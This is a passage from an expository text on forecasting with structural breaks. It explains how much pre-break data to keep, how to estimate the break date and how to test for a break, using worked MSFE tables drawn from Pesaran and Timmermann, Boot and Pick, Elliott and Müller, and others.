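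Boot and Pick point out that this threshold changes what forecasters should test for. The usual test checks whether the break is zero, but forecasters need to know whether its standardised size exceeds 1. When the break date is known, the usual statistic (the squared ratio of the estimated change to its standard error) has to exceed 3.84 to reject a zero break at the 5% level, and 7.00 to reject a standardised size of 1. Some statistically significant breaks therefore fail the stricter test.

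However, a 5% test keeps the full sample unless the evidence against it is strong, which may be too cautious because wrongly ignoring a break can raise the MSFE by more than wrongly discarding the earlier data. At d = 0.5, the standardised size is 2 and using only post-break data lowers the MSFE by 0.12, yet the stricter test would keep the full sample about three times in four.

### Regressions: the same break can matter in one month and not in the next

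Boot and Pick derive the same rule for a regression with several predictors, assuming constant noise variance. They measure the change as the difference between the forecasts that the old and new coefficients would give at the current values of the predictors. The full sample forecasts at least as well as the post-break data alone when that difference is no larger than its standard error. If the forecaster also has to estimate the break date, the threshold is higher, because errors in the date make the post-break forecast less accurate.

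A regression with one predictor shows how much the current values can matter. This example uses the same 80 and 20 observations and noise variance of 1, and the predictor x has mean 0 and variance 1 both before and after the break. At the break, the slope rises by 0.5 and the intercept stays the same, but the forecaster estimates both.

| Current x | Change in the forecast | Standard error of that change | Standardised break size | Effect of ignoring the break on MSFE |
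|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.41 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.79 | +0.44 |

When x is at its mean, the slope has no effect on the forecast, so the break is irrelevant. The full sample remains the better choice until x is about 0.58 standard deviations from its mean. If x is normally distributed, it falls within that range in about 44% of periods. The best estimation window would therefore switch back and forth over time, even though the coefficients had changed only once.

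Moving x away from its mean also increases the effect of any error in the estimated slope on the forecast, because that error is multiplied by x. If the slope had changed by 0.25 instead of 0.5, the full sample would forecast better at every value of x.

A forecaster who wants one rule for all periods can average over the values of the predictor. In their 2006 paper on estimation windows, Pesaran and Timmermann do this for a regression without an intercept, where x is normal with mean 0 and variance ω²:

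MSFE = σ² + ω²(β₂ − β₁)² × T₁(T₁ + 2)/[T(T + 2)] + σ²/(T − 2)

With the sample sizes of the running example and both variances equal to 1, the full-sample MSFE is 1.010 + 0.643(β₂ − β₁)², almost the same expression as before. The post-break MSFE is 1.056, so the two are equal when the slope changes by about 0.27. The formula multiplies the squared change in the slope by ω², so a given change does less harm when the predictor varies little compared with the noise.

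### How much old data should a forecaster keep?

The full sample and the post-break sample are the two extremes, and a window can also start somewhere in between. Suppose a fraction s of the observations in the window come from before the break. With n post-break observations, the window then contains n/(1 − s) observations in total. In the running example, with noise variance 1, this gives

MSFE = 1 + s²d² + (1 − s)/n

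The first few pre-break observations add little squared bias, because it grows with the square of s, while the estimation variance falls in proportion to s from the start. Adding one pre-break observation to the 20 post-break ones lowers the MSFE at least slightly, unless the shift is larger than about one standard deviation of the noise.

The MSFE is lowest where the extra bias from a slightly larger share just cancels the reduction in variance, which happens at

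s = 1/(2nd²)

This is Pesaran and Timmermann's formula for the best pre-break share when the noise variance is the same on both sides of the break. It can give a share larger than the data allow. In the running example, the share cannot exceed 0.8, and the formula reaches that cap at d = 0.18. For any smaller shift, the forecaster should use all the data.

| Shift d | Best pre-break share | Old observations kept | MSFE with the best share | Post-break MSFE | Full-sample MSFE |
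|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 (capped) | 80 | 1.016 | 1.05 | 1.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | about 13 | 1.040 | 1.05 | 1.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | about 2 | 1.0475 | 1.05 | 1.170 |
| 1 | 0.025 | less than 1 | 1.049 | 1.05 | 1.650 |

At d = 0.25, for example, the squared bias is 0.4² × 0.0625 = 0.01 and the estimation variance is 0.6/20 = 0.03, which gives 1.04. A partial window helps most at this shift, but it improves on the better of the two extremes by only 0.01. For larger shifts, the best window is so close to the post-break sample that the choice between them hardly matters.

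A partial window is more useful as protection when the size of the shift is unknown. Always keeping 13 old observations would give an MSFE of 1.03 if the mean had not moved and 1.19 if it had moved by one standard deviation. Using the full sample would give 1.01 and 1.65.

In practice, the forecaster has to put an estimate of the shift into the formula. When the true shift is 0.25, the estimate's standard error is also 0.25, so estimates of 0.1 and 0.5 would both be unsurprising. The forecaster would keep all 80 old observations with an estimate of 0.1, but only two with an estimate of 0.5.

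For regressions in general, Pesaran and Timmermann show that the best pre-break share is higher when the coefficients change less, when the post-break sample is shorter, and when the noise variance rises at the break. The first two results follow from the formula above. Their version for several predictors also implies that the share tends to rise with the number of coefficients, because more coefficients are harder to estimate from a short sample. Altansukh and Osborn note that some pre-break data are often worth including when the post-break sample is short, even if the forecaster has an accurate break date.

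A rise in the noise variance makes old data more useful because the older observations are then more precise. Suppose the noise variance was 0.25 before the break and is 1 after it. At d = 0.5, the best pre-break share rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that if the mean did not shift, the forecaster should use the whole sample for the point forecast but only the post-break variance for the range around it.

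When the noise variance falls at a break, adding a little old data can make the estimate worse, even if adding a lot improves it. Suppose the mean has not shifted, but the noise variance was 4 before the break and is 1 now. The estimation variance of the post-break average is 0.05. Including ten old observations raises it to 0.067, because an ordinary average gives noisy old data the same weight as precise new data. The estimation variance falls below 0.05 only with more than 40 old observations, and with all 80 it is 0.034.

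### Autoregressions: old data can reduce bias as well

These results assume that the predictors are strictly exogenous, meaning independent of the noise at every date. The post-break estimates then have no bias, so pre-break data can add bias but not reduce it. Autoregressions violate this assumption because their predictors are past values of the series, which contain earlier noise.

Least squares underestimates the slope of a persistent autoregression in small samples, even when there is no break. A persistent series can stay above or below its long-run mean for a long time, but in a short sample the forecaster mistakes the sample average for that mean. The series then seems to return to its mean more readily than it really does, which makes the estimated slope too low.

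Estimates of an autoregression's slope can be heavily biased in small samples. In simulations with a true slope of 0.9, reported in Pesaran and Timmermann's 2003 paper, the estimates were too low by an average of 0.37 with 10 observations, 0.20 with 20 and 0.04 with 100. A forecaster who discards all data from before a recent break is left with a small sample, where this bias is worst.

Adding pre-break data affects the bias of the slope estimate in two ways. The longer sample reduces the downward small-sample bias, and the old data pull the estimate towards the old slope. The second effect offsets the small-sample bias if the slope fell at the break, but adds to it if the slope rose.

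Pesaran and Timmermann simulated each case 50,000 times. The table shows the average error in the estimated slope with 20 post-break observations.

| Slope before and after the break | No old data | 5 old observations | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, no break | −0.200 | −0.162 | −0.136 | −0.082 | −0.033 |
| Falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | −0.125 | −0.003 | +0.051 | +0.156 | +0.243 |
| Rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | −0.214 | −0.200 | −0.190 | −0.200 | −0.233 |
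| Rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | −0.214 | −0.222 | −0.233 | −0.292 | −0.401 |

When the slope fell, adding five pre-break observations removed almost all of the bias. Even with 100 post-break observations, adding three pre-break ones made the estimate slightly more accurate on average. When the slope rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the two effects roughly cancelled. Only the largest rise produced the textbook pattern, in which the bias gets worse from the first pre-break observation added.

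Pesaran and Timmermann think this is likely to be an important reason why it is hard to beat an expanding window by using only post-break data. The table supports a narrower claim, that a few old observations reduce the bias after a fall in the slope. Including 100 of them overshoots, leaving a bias about twice as large as the original in the opposite direction. An expanding window on a long series would include far more than a few, so if it still forecasts well, much of the reason must be the lower variance of its estimates.

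### Biased coefficients, unbiased forecasts

A biased slope doesn't necessarily make the forecasts too high or too low on average. Pesaran and Timmermann prove that the average forecast error is zero, even after a break in the slopes or the noise variance, provided that the long-run mean has not changed and the distribution of the noise is symmetric. (They also require the relevant averages to be finite.)

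The proof relies on symmetry. Reversing the sign of every shock in any possible history of the series produces its mirror image around the long-run mean. Least squares gives the same slope for both histories, but the forecast errors have opposite signs. Both histories are equally likely, so the errors cancel on average. If the mean has shifted, reversing the shocks no longer produces a mirror image, and the argument fails.

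The errors cancel across periods when the series is above its mean and periods when it is below. In any one period, the forecast can still have a predictable error. If the latest observation is above the mean and the estimated slope is too low, the forecast returns to the mean too quickly and tends to be too low. These errors add to the MSFE even though they average to zero.

### What happens to forecast accuracy?

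Pesaran and Timmermann also simulated one-step-ahead forecasts from these models. The next table, again with 20 post-break observations, shows their root mean squared errors converted to MSFEs and divided by the new noise variance, so a forecaster who knew the true parameters would score 1. The slope is 0.9 unless the first column gives another value.

| What changes at the break | No old data | 5 old observations | 10 | 30 | 100 |
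|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Slope rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.48 |
| Slope rises from 0.6 to 1 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.51 |
| Long-run mean moves from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 1 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Noise standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 2 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Noise standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 1.18 |

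The case against using the full sample is clearest when the slope increases sharply. Including about five pre-break observations gave the best forecasts, but it lowered the MSFE by only about 0.01 compared with using none, and including 100 raised the MSFE by more than 0.3. If the slope rises to 1, the series becomes a random walk, which has no long-run mean, but a forecaster who relied on the old data would keep predicting a return to one.

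For a smaller rise in the slope, from 0.6 to 0.9, Pesaran and Timmermann found that the best window included 10 to 20 observations from before the break. Long windows were also much less harmful. With 100 observations on each side of the break, the MSFE was about 1.04, compared with 1.01 for a series with no break.

In the last row, the forecast error rises and then falls as old observations are added, as it did in the calculation for the mean with noisier old data. A few noisy observations made the forecast much worse, but 100 of them made it better than using none. This depended on the post-break sample being short. With 30 or more observations from the quieter regime, it was best to discard all the old data.

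In the running example, ignoring a shift in the mean of one standard deviation raised the MSFE to 1.65. But in the autoregression, a shift of the same size did so little harm that the longest window was still best. The difference comes from the slope of 0.9. An autoregressive forecast starts from the latest observation, which already reflects the new level of the series, and moves only a tenth of the way towards the long-run mean. Doubling the mean from 1 to 2 raises the intercept from 0.1 to 0.2, so the old and new parameters give one-step forecasts that differ by 0.1.

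Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that an expanding window is hard to beat when the mean shifts, at least for breaks of about this size. But they forecast only one step ahead. Ten steps ahead, the forecast would have moved about 65% of the way to the long-run mean, and forecasts from the old and new parameters would differ by 0.65.

They also calculated the MSFE when the latest observation is one noise standard deviation above the mean. Old data look much better here. With 20 post-break observations, adding 100 old ones reduced the MSFE from 1.34 to 1.07 after a rise in the slope from 0.6 to 0.9, and from 1.14 to 1.08 after a fall from 0.9 to 0.6. Even after the large rise from 0.3 to 0.9, the old observations reduced the MSFE from 1.33 to 1.19.

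These figures deserve less weight for two reasons. First, with a slope of 0.9, a typical observation is 2.3 noise standard deviations from the mean, so the chosen starting point is unusually close to the mean, where errors in the estimated slope add less to the forecast error. Second, the simulations fixed the latest observation and drew the estimation samples independently of it. In practice the latest observation is the end of the sample, so a forecaster whose short sample lies well above the mean will usually be forecasting from a point above the mean too. Treating the two as unrelated exaggerates the forecast errors from short samples, which probably explains why the post-break forecast after the largest rise in the slope has an MSFE of 1.33 here but only 1.14 in the table.

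Even in these more favourable results, adding old data sometimes made forecasts worse. After the slope fell, adding 100 pre-break observations to 100 post-break ones raised the MSFE from 1.02 to 1.05. Second-order autoregressions, which use the previous two values of the series, gave broadly similar results to the first-order model.

### Cointegrated systems

Some series, which econometricians call cointegrated, have no fixed mean of their own but move together in the long run. For example, interest rates on three-month and four-month loans may each wander widely while the gap between them stays within a narrow range. Econometricians often forecast such series with a vector error-correction model, which uses the group's distance from its usual relationship to predict how each series will change.

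Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, extended the analysis of autoregressions to these models. The simulations used a random walk and a second series that followed it:

y₁,ₜ = ρ + θy₂,ₜ₋₁ + noise

Before the break, ρ was 2 and θ was 0.5. At the break, ρ changed to 3.5 or 0.5, and θ changed to 0.9 or 0.1. Nocciola tested all four combinations, varied the number of observations on each side of the break, and measured the combined one-step forecast error for the two series.

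When only ten post-break observations were available, the largest window, with 100 old observations, gave the best forecasts in all four cases. But adding the first four or five old observations made the forecasts worse, and only larger additions improved them. In the case where ρ rose and θ fell, it took about 20 old observations to improve on using none. In the autoregressions, however, a few old observations usually helped when the coefficients had changed.

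With 100 post-break observations, the best windows included three, two, three and zero pre-break observations. The best window included none when ρ fell and θ rose, because the bias from the old data added to the bias that the estimates already had, much as it does in an autoregression whose slope has risen.

The results for breaks in the noise variance followed the earlier pattern. When both series became noisier, the longest window was always best. When both became less noisy, the longest window was best with ten post-break observations, but a window with no pre-break data was best with 100.

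Nocciola's simulations cover a narrow set of breaks and do not vary their size systematically, so the longest window may not be best after a recent break that is larger. The estimation samples were also independent of the latest observation, as they were in the conditional results for autoregressions. This independence probably makes short windows look worse than they are.

Nocciola also applied the method to US interest rates at maturities of one to four months, from 1970 to 1987, using a break date from earlier research. With 20 post-break observations, the longest window gave the smallest error. With 80, the best window included only two pre-break observations. These results match the simulations, but each error comes from a single forecast, so chance could easily have produced the same ranking.

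## How much accuracy is lost because the break date is unknown?

So far the forecaster has known the break date. In practice the forecaster has to estimate it, usually from the same observations used for the forecast. Thresholds calculated by Boot and Pick give a rough idea of how much accuracy this loses. In the running example, if the mean shifts by about a third of a noise standard deviation, estimating the date raises the post-break forecast's MSFE from 1.05 to about 1.08, just enough to cancel its advantage over the full-sample forecast.

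### Estimating the date

Forecasters usually estimate the break date by least squares. For each candidate date, they fit the model separately to the observations before and after it and add up the squared residuals (the gaps between fitted and actual values) from both fits. They then choose the date with the smallest total. If the noise variance is constant, the statistic used in the sup-Wald test is also largest at that date, so forecasters can use the same search to test for a break and to date it.

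For a shift in the mean, with noise variance 1 and T observations, the statistic at candidate date t is

W(t) = (average after t − average up to t)² / [1/t + 1/(T − t)]

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two averages. Suppose the mean in the running example rises by 1. Without noise, the statistic would be 16 at the true break date, observation 80, but 9.3 at observation 70 and 11.3 at observation 85. Noise adds 1 to the expected value at every date and can move individual values by much more, but the peak will usually be near observation 80. If the mean rises by only 0.25, the three values without noise are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.7, and noise largely determines where the peak falls.

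Forecasters normally exclude candidate dates near the ends of the sample, because a model fitted to a handful of observations is unreliable. They often trim 15% from each end, which leaves observations 15 to 85 as candidates in a sample of 100. The search then cannot find a break in the last 15 observations. Casini and Perron (2019), in *Continuous Record Laplace-based Inference about the Break Date in Structural Change Models*, warn that heavy trimming also distorts the estimated dates of breaks the search can find, which tend to be too late for breaks in the first half of the sample and too early for breaks in the second half.

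### Several breaks

The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method chooses the dates that give the smallest sum of squared residuals, subject to a minimum length for each segment. Trying every combination would be slow, because there are about 71.5 million ways to place five breaks in a sample of 100 observations. But the sample contains only 5,050 different runs of consecutive observations, so their algorithm calculates the squared residuals for each run once and then works out the best way to join runs together.

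The forecaster also has to decide how many breaks there are. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, describe the usual sequence of tests. The first compares no breaks with one or more. If it rejects stability, the next compares one break with two, and so on until a test fails to reject or the count reaches a maximum, commonly five. Each extra test is another chance to find a break that isn't there, so Boldea and Hall suggest testing each of the five steps at the 1% level to keep the overall error rate at 5% or below. They also recommend taking critical values from artificial samples with no break in the coefficients instead of from published tables, because the tables assume that the variances of the data are stable, which is doubtful for most macroeconomic series.

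A forecaster mainly needs the date of the latest break, but searching for a single break can give the wrong one. Casini and Perron explain that in a long sample, the search selects whichever break most improves the fit. If that is an old, large break, the data after it, which the forecaster would treat as stable, will still contain a newer one.

### Why the dates of small breaks stay uncertain

A longer sample may not help the forecaster date a break more precisely. Casini and Perron note that, for a break of fixed size, the forecaster can eventually learn where the break falls as a fraction of the sample, but not its exact date. Observations from decades before or after the break help to estimate the two sets of parameters, but they add little information about the quarter in which the parameters changed. If the date is uncertain by ten quarters, it may stay that uncertain as the series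 grows, although ten quarters is a smaller share of a longer series.

For small breaks, even the fraction can remain uncertain. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, a working paper that they published in 2007, argue that the standard theory assumes breaks so large that a test would be certain to find them in a long enough sample. Economists test for breaks because they are unsure whether one happened. Elliott and Müller therefore studied local breaks, whose size shrinks with the square root of the sample size:

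shift = d/√T

With d = 4 and noise variance 1, the shift is 0.4 in a sample of 100 and 0.2 in a sample of 400. The standard error of the estimated shift shrinks at the same rate, so the break remains equally hard to detect. Assuming a shrinking shift makes it possible to use large-sample mathematics without making the break obvious, though nobody thinks real breaks get smaller as data accumulate. If even the best test cannot establish for certain that a break exists, no method can reliably determine when it happened.

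The usual confidence interval for the break date, which Bai proposed in 1997, relies on the theory for large breaks. Its width is inversely proportional to the square of the estimated shift. The search tends to select dates at which noise exaggerates the shift, which probably helps explain why the intervals are too short when breaks are small.

Elliott and Müller propose an alternative confidence set for the break date. For each candidate date, they allow for a break there and test for a break at any other date. The set contains every candidate date for which the test finds no evidence of another break. It can consist of several separate stretches of dates.

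They compared the two methods in simulations that include a mean shift after observation 20 of 100. If the noise is independent and has constant variance, reversing the order of the observations turns this case into the running example, so the results apply to it too.

| Shift in noise standard deviations | Chance that a 5% Nyblom test finds the break | Usual 95% interval: how often it contains the true date | Usual interval: average length | Elliott and Müller's 95% set: how often it contains the true date | Their set: average length |
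|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19% | 66% | 46 | 95% | 83 |
| 0.8 | 62% | 85% | 30 | 95% | 56 |
| 1.2 | 94% | 93% | 16 | 95% | 27 |
| 1.6 | almost 100% | 96% | 10 | 95% | 15 |

With a shift of 0.4, the usual interval misses the true date in about a third of samples. Elliott and Müller's set is reliable, but it contains 83 of the 100 dates on average, so it rules out very few. The usual interval can also be too short when a test would almost certainly detect the break. In Elliott and Müller's large-sample calculations for a break halfway through the sample, the test had a 95% chance of detecting a break of one particular size, but the usual interval for that break contained the true date only 86% of the time.

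Breaks that are small in this sense can matter a great deal to an economy. Quarterly US GDP growth has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Elliott and Müller say that a shift of less than 0.25 points a quarter would be very hard to detect, let alone date, although 0.25 points a quarter is a full point a year. They calculate that with 180 quarters of data, the usual interval is roughly accurate only if annual growth shifts by more than 3.5 points.

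Real breaks don't shrink as the sample grows, so a long enough sample eventually helps, but it may have to be very long. In simulations reported in *Asymptotic properties of Bayesian inference in linear regression with a structural break* (2022), the usual interval for the smallest break contained the true date in 53% of samples of 100 observations, 75% of samples of 500 and 85% of samples of 1,000.

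### What a wrong date does to the forecast

Elliott and Müller (2008) point out in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference* that the effect of choosing the wrong break date depends on whether it is too late or too early. If it is too late, the forecaster discards some post-break data, so the estimates are unbiased but less precise than they could have been. If it is too early, the forecaster includes some pre-break data, which brings back the trade-off between bias and estimation variance.

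The next table shows the MSFE in the running example if the forecaster averages all observations after the date in the first column. The true break date is 80.

| Date the forecaster uses | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.067 | 1.067 | 1.067 |
| 80 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| 70 | 1.040 | 1.061 | 1.144 |
| 50 | 1.043 | 1.110 | 1.380 |
| 20 | 1.048 | 1.153 | 1.575 |

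When the shift is 0.25, even a break date 60 observations too early gives a slightly better forecast than the true date. But when the shift is 1, a date only ten observations too early adds 0.09 to the MSFE, about five times as much as a date five observations too late does.

These figures understate the problem because they assume that the forecaster's error is unrelated to the noise in the data. A search picks the date at which the two averages differ most, so it tends to pick dates at which noise has made them differ. Suppose the mean never shifted, but the last 20 observations happen to average 0.67 more than the first 80. The statistic at observation 80 is then about 7.2. In a stable series, a search over the middle 70% of the sample finds a value at least that high about 10% of the time. A forecaster who accepts the apparent break will forecast 0.54 above the full-sample average, with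 an expected squared error of about 1.30, compared with 1.01 for the full-sample forecast. Always averaging the last 20 observations, without searching, would give an MSFE of 1.05.

Elliott and Müller estimated the break date by least squares and then tested hypotheses about the post-break parameter as if that date were correct. A test that should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it almost 30% of the time in the worst case. The rejection rate exceeded 10% at every break date for breaks smaller than five standard errors of the full-sample estimate, and at some dates even for breaks of 11 standard errors. In the running example, these are shifts of 0.5 and 1.1.

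They illustrate the difficulty with US productivity growth, which seemed to rise in the mid-1990s. Other researchers had informally dated the rise to the last quarter of 1995, but least squares dated it to the first quarter of 1997. The first date gives a 95% confidence interval for current growth of 1.36% to 3.42%, and the second gives 1.97% to 3.27%. The midpoints, which a forecaster would use as point forecasts, are 2.4% and 2.6%. Both intervals assume that a break occurred, although a stability test could not reject a constant mean even at the 10% level.

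### How large must a break be before modelling it helps?

If the forecaster knows the break date, the post-break and full-sample forecasts have the same MSFE when the standardised break size is 1. Boot and Pick calculated how far this threshold rises when the forecaster has to estimate the date. They found no usable formula for the distribution of the estimated date, so they simulated local breaks of many sizes at dates between 15% and 85% of the way through the sample, with 50,000 series for each combination of size and date. In each series they estimated the date by searching that same range. They then found the break size at which the two forecasts had the same MSFE.

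The table converts some of Boot and Pick's results to a shift in the mean with 100 observations and noise variance 1. The conversion is approximate because their results are for very long samples. The last two columns show the MSFE of the post-break forecast at the shift size where it has the same MSFE as the full-sample forecast when the break date is estimated.

| Break after observation | Tie with known date: shift | Tie with estimated date: standardised size | Tie with estimated date: shift | Post-break MSFE with known date | Post-break MSFE with estimated date |
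|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.28 | 2.99 | 0.84 | 1.012 | 1.026 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 0.68 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.95 | 0.39 | 1.020 | 1.048 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 1.31 | 0.33 | 1.050 | 1.079 |
| 85 | 0.28 | 1.18 | 0.33 | 1.067 | 1.089 |

At these break sizes, having to estimate the date adds between 1.4% and 2.9% of the noise variance to the MSFE. That is small compared with the unavoidable noise but large compared with the rest of the forecast error. For a break halfway through the sample, having to estimate the date more than doubles the estimation error, from 0.020 to 0.048.

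The threshold falls as the break moves later in the sample, partly because the likely dating errors change. With 15% trimming, the estimated date of a break after observation 20 can be at most five observations too early, but up to 65 too late, so most large errors discard useful data. For a break after observation 80, the largest possible errors are dates that are too early. These bring in old data, which at least reduces the estimation variance. Boot and Pick add that this reduction is worth more when the post-break sample is short.

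The bias from ignoring a break also depends on how much of the full sample predates it. If the break comes after observation 20, only a fifth of the sample is old data, and ignoring a shift of d adds a squared bias of 0.04d², compared with 0.64d² if the break comes after observation 80. An early shift must therefore be much larger than a late one before the bias from ignoring it outweighs the errors from estimating its date.

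The highest thresholds therefore apply to breaks that matter little for the forecast. For a break after observation 20, the forecaster should ignore shifts of up to 0.68, compared with 0.25 if the date were known. But even for a shift of 0.68, knowing the date would lower the MSFE by only 0.016. Recent breaks can hurt the forecast far more, and for a break after observation 80 the threshold rises only from 0.25 to 0.33.

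The thresholds also depend on how much of the sample the forecaster searches for a break. In their online appendix, Boot and Pick (2019) repeat the calculation with only 5% trimmed from each end. The standardised break size at which the forecasts tie rises from 1.95 to 2.53 for a break in the middle of the sample, and from 1.31 to 1.84 for a break 80% of the way through. In the running example, the second increase raises the threshold from a shift of 0.33 to 0.46. With a wider search, the forecaster can find more recent breaks, but can also mistake noise in the last few observations for a break, which would leave a very short estimation window.

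### Testing whether a break matters for the forecast

Boot and Pick extended their stricter test, which asks whether a break is large enough for the post-break forecast to be more accurate, to breaks with an unknown date. It works as follows:

1. For each possible break date, find the break size at which the two forecasts tie.
2. For a break of exactly that size, find the critical value that the largest statistic exceeds in 5% of samples.
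3. Calculate the largest statistic in the actual data, and compare it with the critical value for the estimated date.

As with a known date, the statistic measures the change in the forecast at the current values of the predictors.

The 5% critical values of Boot and Pick's test fall from 23.71 for a break 15% of the way through the sample to 16.74 at the middle and 11.37 at 85%. The ordinary sup-Wald test has a single critical value of 8.85. It is lower because that test only has to allow for the largest statistic that noise could produce in a stable series, while Boot and Pick's test also has to allow for a real break that is not worth modelling. Even if the forecaster knew the break date, a break of standardised size 2.99 would produce a statistic above about 21.5 in 5% of samples, and a break of size 1.18 would produce one above about 8 equally often. Searching over many dates raises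 these thresholds to 23.71 and 11.37.

As with a known date, a break can be statistically significant without being worth modelling. Suppose a forecaster with 100 observations estimates that the mean rose by 1 after observation 20. The test statistic is 16, which exceeds the ordinary test's 1% critical value of 12.35 but not Boot and Pick's critical value of 22.29 for that date. So the forecaster has good evidence that the mean changed, but not that discarding the first 20 observations will improve the forecast. The two tests are closer for an estimated break after observation 80, where the estimated shift has to exceed 0.74 to be significant in the ordinary test and 0.88 in Boot and Pick's.

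A non-significant test result is weak evidence that the full sample gives a better forecast. The test often misses breaks that matter, as does the version for a known date. One of Boot and Pick's simulations had 120 observations and a mean shift three-quarters of the way through. The shift was two standard errors larger than the size at which the full-sample and post-break forecasts are equally accurate, but the test detected it only 53% of the time. For a simple mean plus noise, ignoring a shift that large would give an MSFE of about 1.30, compared with 1.03 for a post-break forecast with a known date. A forecaster who wants the lowest MSFE should probably use a less strict significance level than 5%.

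The test also performs worse on persistent series. In an autoregression with a slope of 0.9 and 120 observations, it detected a break two standard errors above the tie only 9% of the time when the break came 15% of the way through the sample. At the tie, where it should reject 5% of the time, its rejection rate ranged from 2% to 10% depending on the break date. With 480 observations, these rates were much closer to 5%.

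Boot and Pick assume that the sample contains a single break and that the forecaster wants to minimise squared error. They prove that the test is nearly as powerful as one that uses the true date, but the proof holds only as the significance level tends to zero. At a very strict level, the test rejects only when the evidence is overwhelming, and in those samples the estimated date is almost always close to the true one, so basing the critical value on the estimated date makes little difference. At the 5% level, the evidence comes from simulations of very long samples, in which the test rejected between 3% and 7% of the time at the tie and had power close to that of a test using the true date. Many breaks near the tie are too small to pass the test and their dates remain uncertain, so these results do not mean that forecasters can date breaks accurately in general.

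### Does it help to test first?

A forecaster can use a break test as a pre-test to choose between the full-sample and post-break forecasts, hoping to model large breaks and ignore small ones. But the same noise affects both the test and the forecast. The test is most likely to detect a small break when noise has exaggerated it, which is also when the post-break estimates are likely to be furthest from the truth. It may also miss a larger break because noise has hidden it, leaving the forecaster with a badly biased full-sample forecast.

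The evidence on pre-testing is mixed. In simulations, Pesaran and Timmermann found that it could improve forecasts when the date and size of the break were unknown, but that this depended crucially on how well the forecaster located the break. Knowing the date could help even when the size was unknown. Elliott and Müller found that pre-testing made their tests of the post-break parameter even less reliable, and that the problem extended to larger breaks.

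These findings are compatible because confidence intervals and point forecasts serve different goals. When a pre-test misses a break, the forecaster uses the full sample, which gives precise but biased estimates. A confidence interval that ignores the bias will be too narrow and centred in the wrong place, so it may rarely contain the true parameter. The point forecast can still have a lower MSFE than the post-break forecast if the bias is small enough. Forecasters therefore have more reason to worry about pre-testing if they report a range of uncertainty as well as a point forecast.

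## Can a forecaster choose how much old data to keep?

The best estimation window depends on the date and size of the break, and forecasters often estimate both poorly. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) therefore set out five practical procedures and test them on simulated data. Two rely on an estimated break date, while the other three can work without one, either by checking which windows would have forecast the latest observations well or by averaging over many windows.

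### The five procedures

- Post-break window. The forecaster estimates the date of the latest break with Bai and Perron's method and fits the model to the data after it. If the method finds no break, the forecaster uses the full sample.
- Trade-off window. The forecaster estimates the break date, then the coefficients and noise variance on each side of it, and puts these estimates into the formula for the best pre-break share.
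- Cross-validation. The forecaster reserves the last part of the sample as a test period. For each possible starting point, the forecaster moves through the test period one observation at a time, fitting the model to the data from that starting point up to the present and forecasting the next observation. The forecaster picks the starting point with the smallest average squared error and refits the model on all the data since then.
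- Error-weighted average. The forecaster runs the same test but keeps every window. The final forecast is an average of the forecasts from all of them, with weights inversely proportional to their average squared errors.
- Simple average. The forecaster gives the forecasts from all the windows equal weight, so there is no need for a test period.

The last three procedures can also use an estimated break date. The forecaster then leaves out any window that starts well after the break, because such a window would discard useful data.

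In their simulations, Pesaran and Timmermann reserved the last 25% of the sample for testing and required every window to contain at least 10% of the sample. In the running example, the test period would start at observation 76, and no window could start later than observation 65. The new mean begins at observation 81, so cross-validation would always keep at least 16 old observations. Even if the forecaster always picked the shortest window allowed, the MSFE would be 1.225 for a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 1.05 for the post-break forecast with a known break date.

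The simple average can include windows that start as late as observation 90. Each of the newest 11 observations gets a weight of about 2.5%, and the oldest gets about 0.01%.

### What the simulations found

Pesaran and Timmermann simulated a series y that depends on its own previous value and on the previous value of a second series, x:

yₜ = c + ayₜ₋₁ + bxₜ₋₁ + noise

The second series is an AR(1) with a slope of 0.9. Before the break, a is 0.9, b is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. When a or b changes, the intercept c changes too, so that the long-run mean stays the same. The samples had 100 or 200 observations, with a break 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. Pesaran and Timmermann drew 5,000 samples for each case.

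The table shows each procedure's MSFE for one-step forecasts divided by the MSFE of the full-sample forecast, for a break after observation 75 of 100. Ratios below 1 mean the procedure did better than ignoring the break.

| What changes at the break | Post-break window, estimated date | Trade-off window, estimated date | Cross-validation, no date | Error-weighted average, no date | Simple average, no date |
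|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.014 | 1.030 |
| a falls to 0.7 | 0.649 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.884 | 0.732 |
| a falls to 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.531 | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.677 |
| b rises to 1.5 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.828 | 0.873 | 0.791 |
| b rises to 2 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.559 | 0.764 | 0.563 |
| Noise standard deviation rises to 4 | 1.207 | 1.191 | 1.030 | 1.017 | 1.038 |
| Noise standard deviation falls to 0.5 | 1.008 | 1.008 | 1.024 | 1.010 | 1.017 |

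When there was no break, the procedures raised the MSFE by at most about 3% compared with using the full sample. When a coefficient changed, all of them lowered it, and after the largest change in b, the estimated post-break window lowered it by 60%.

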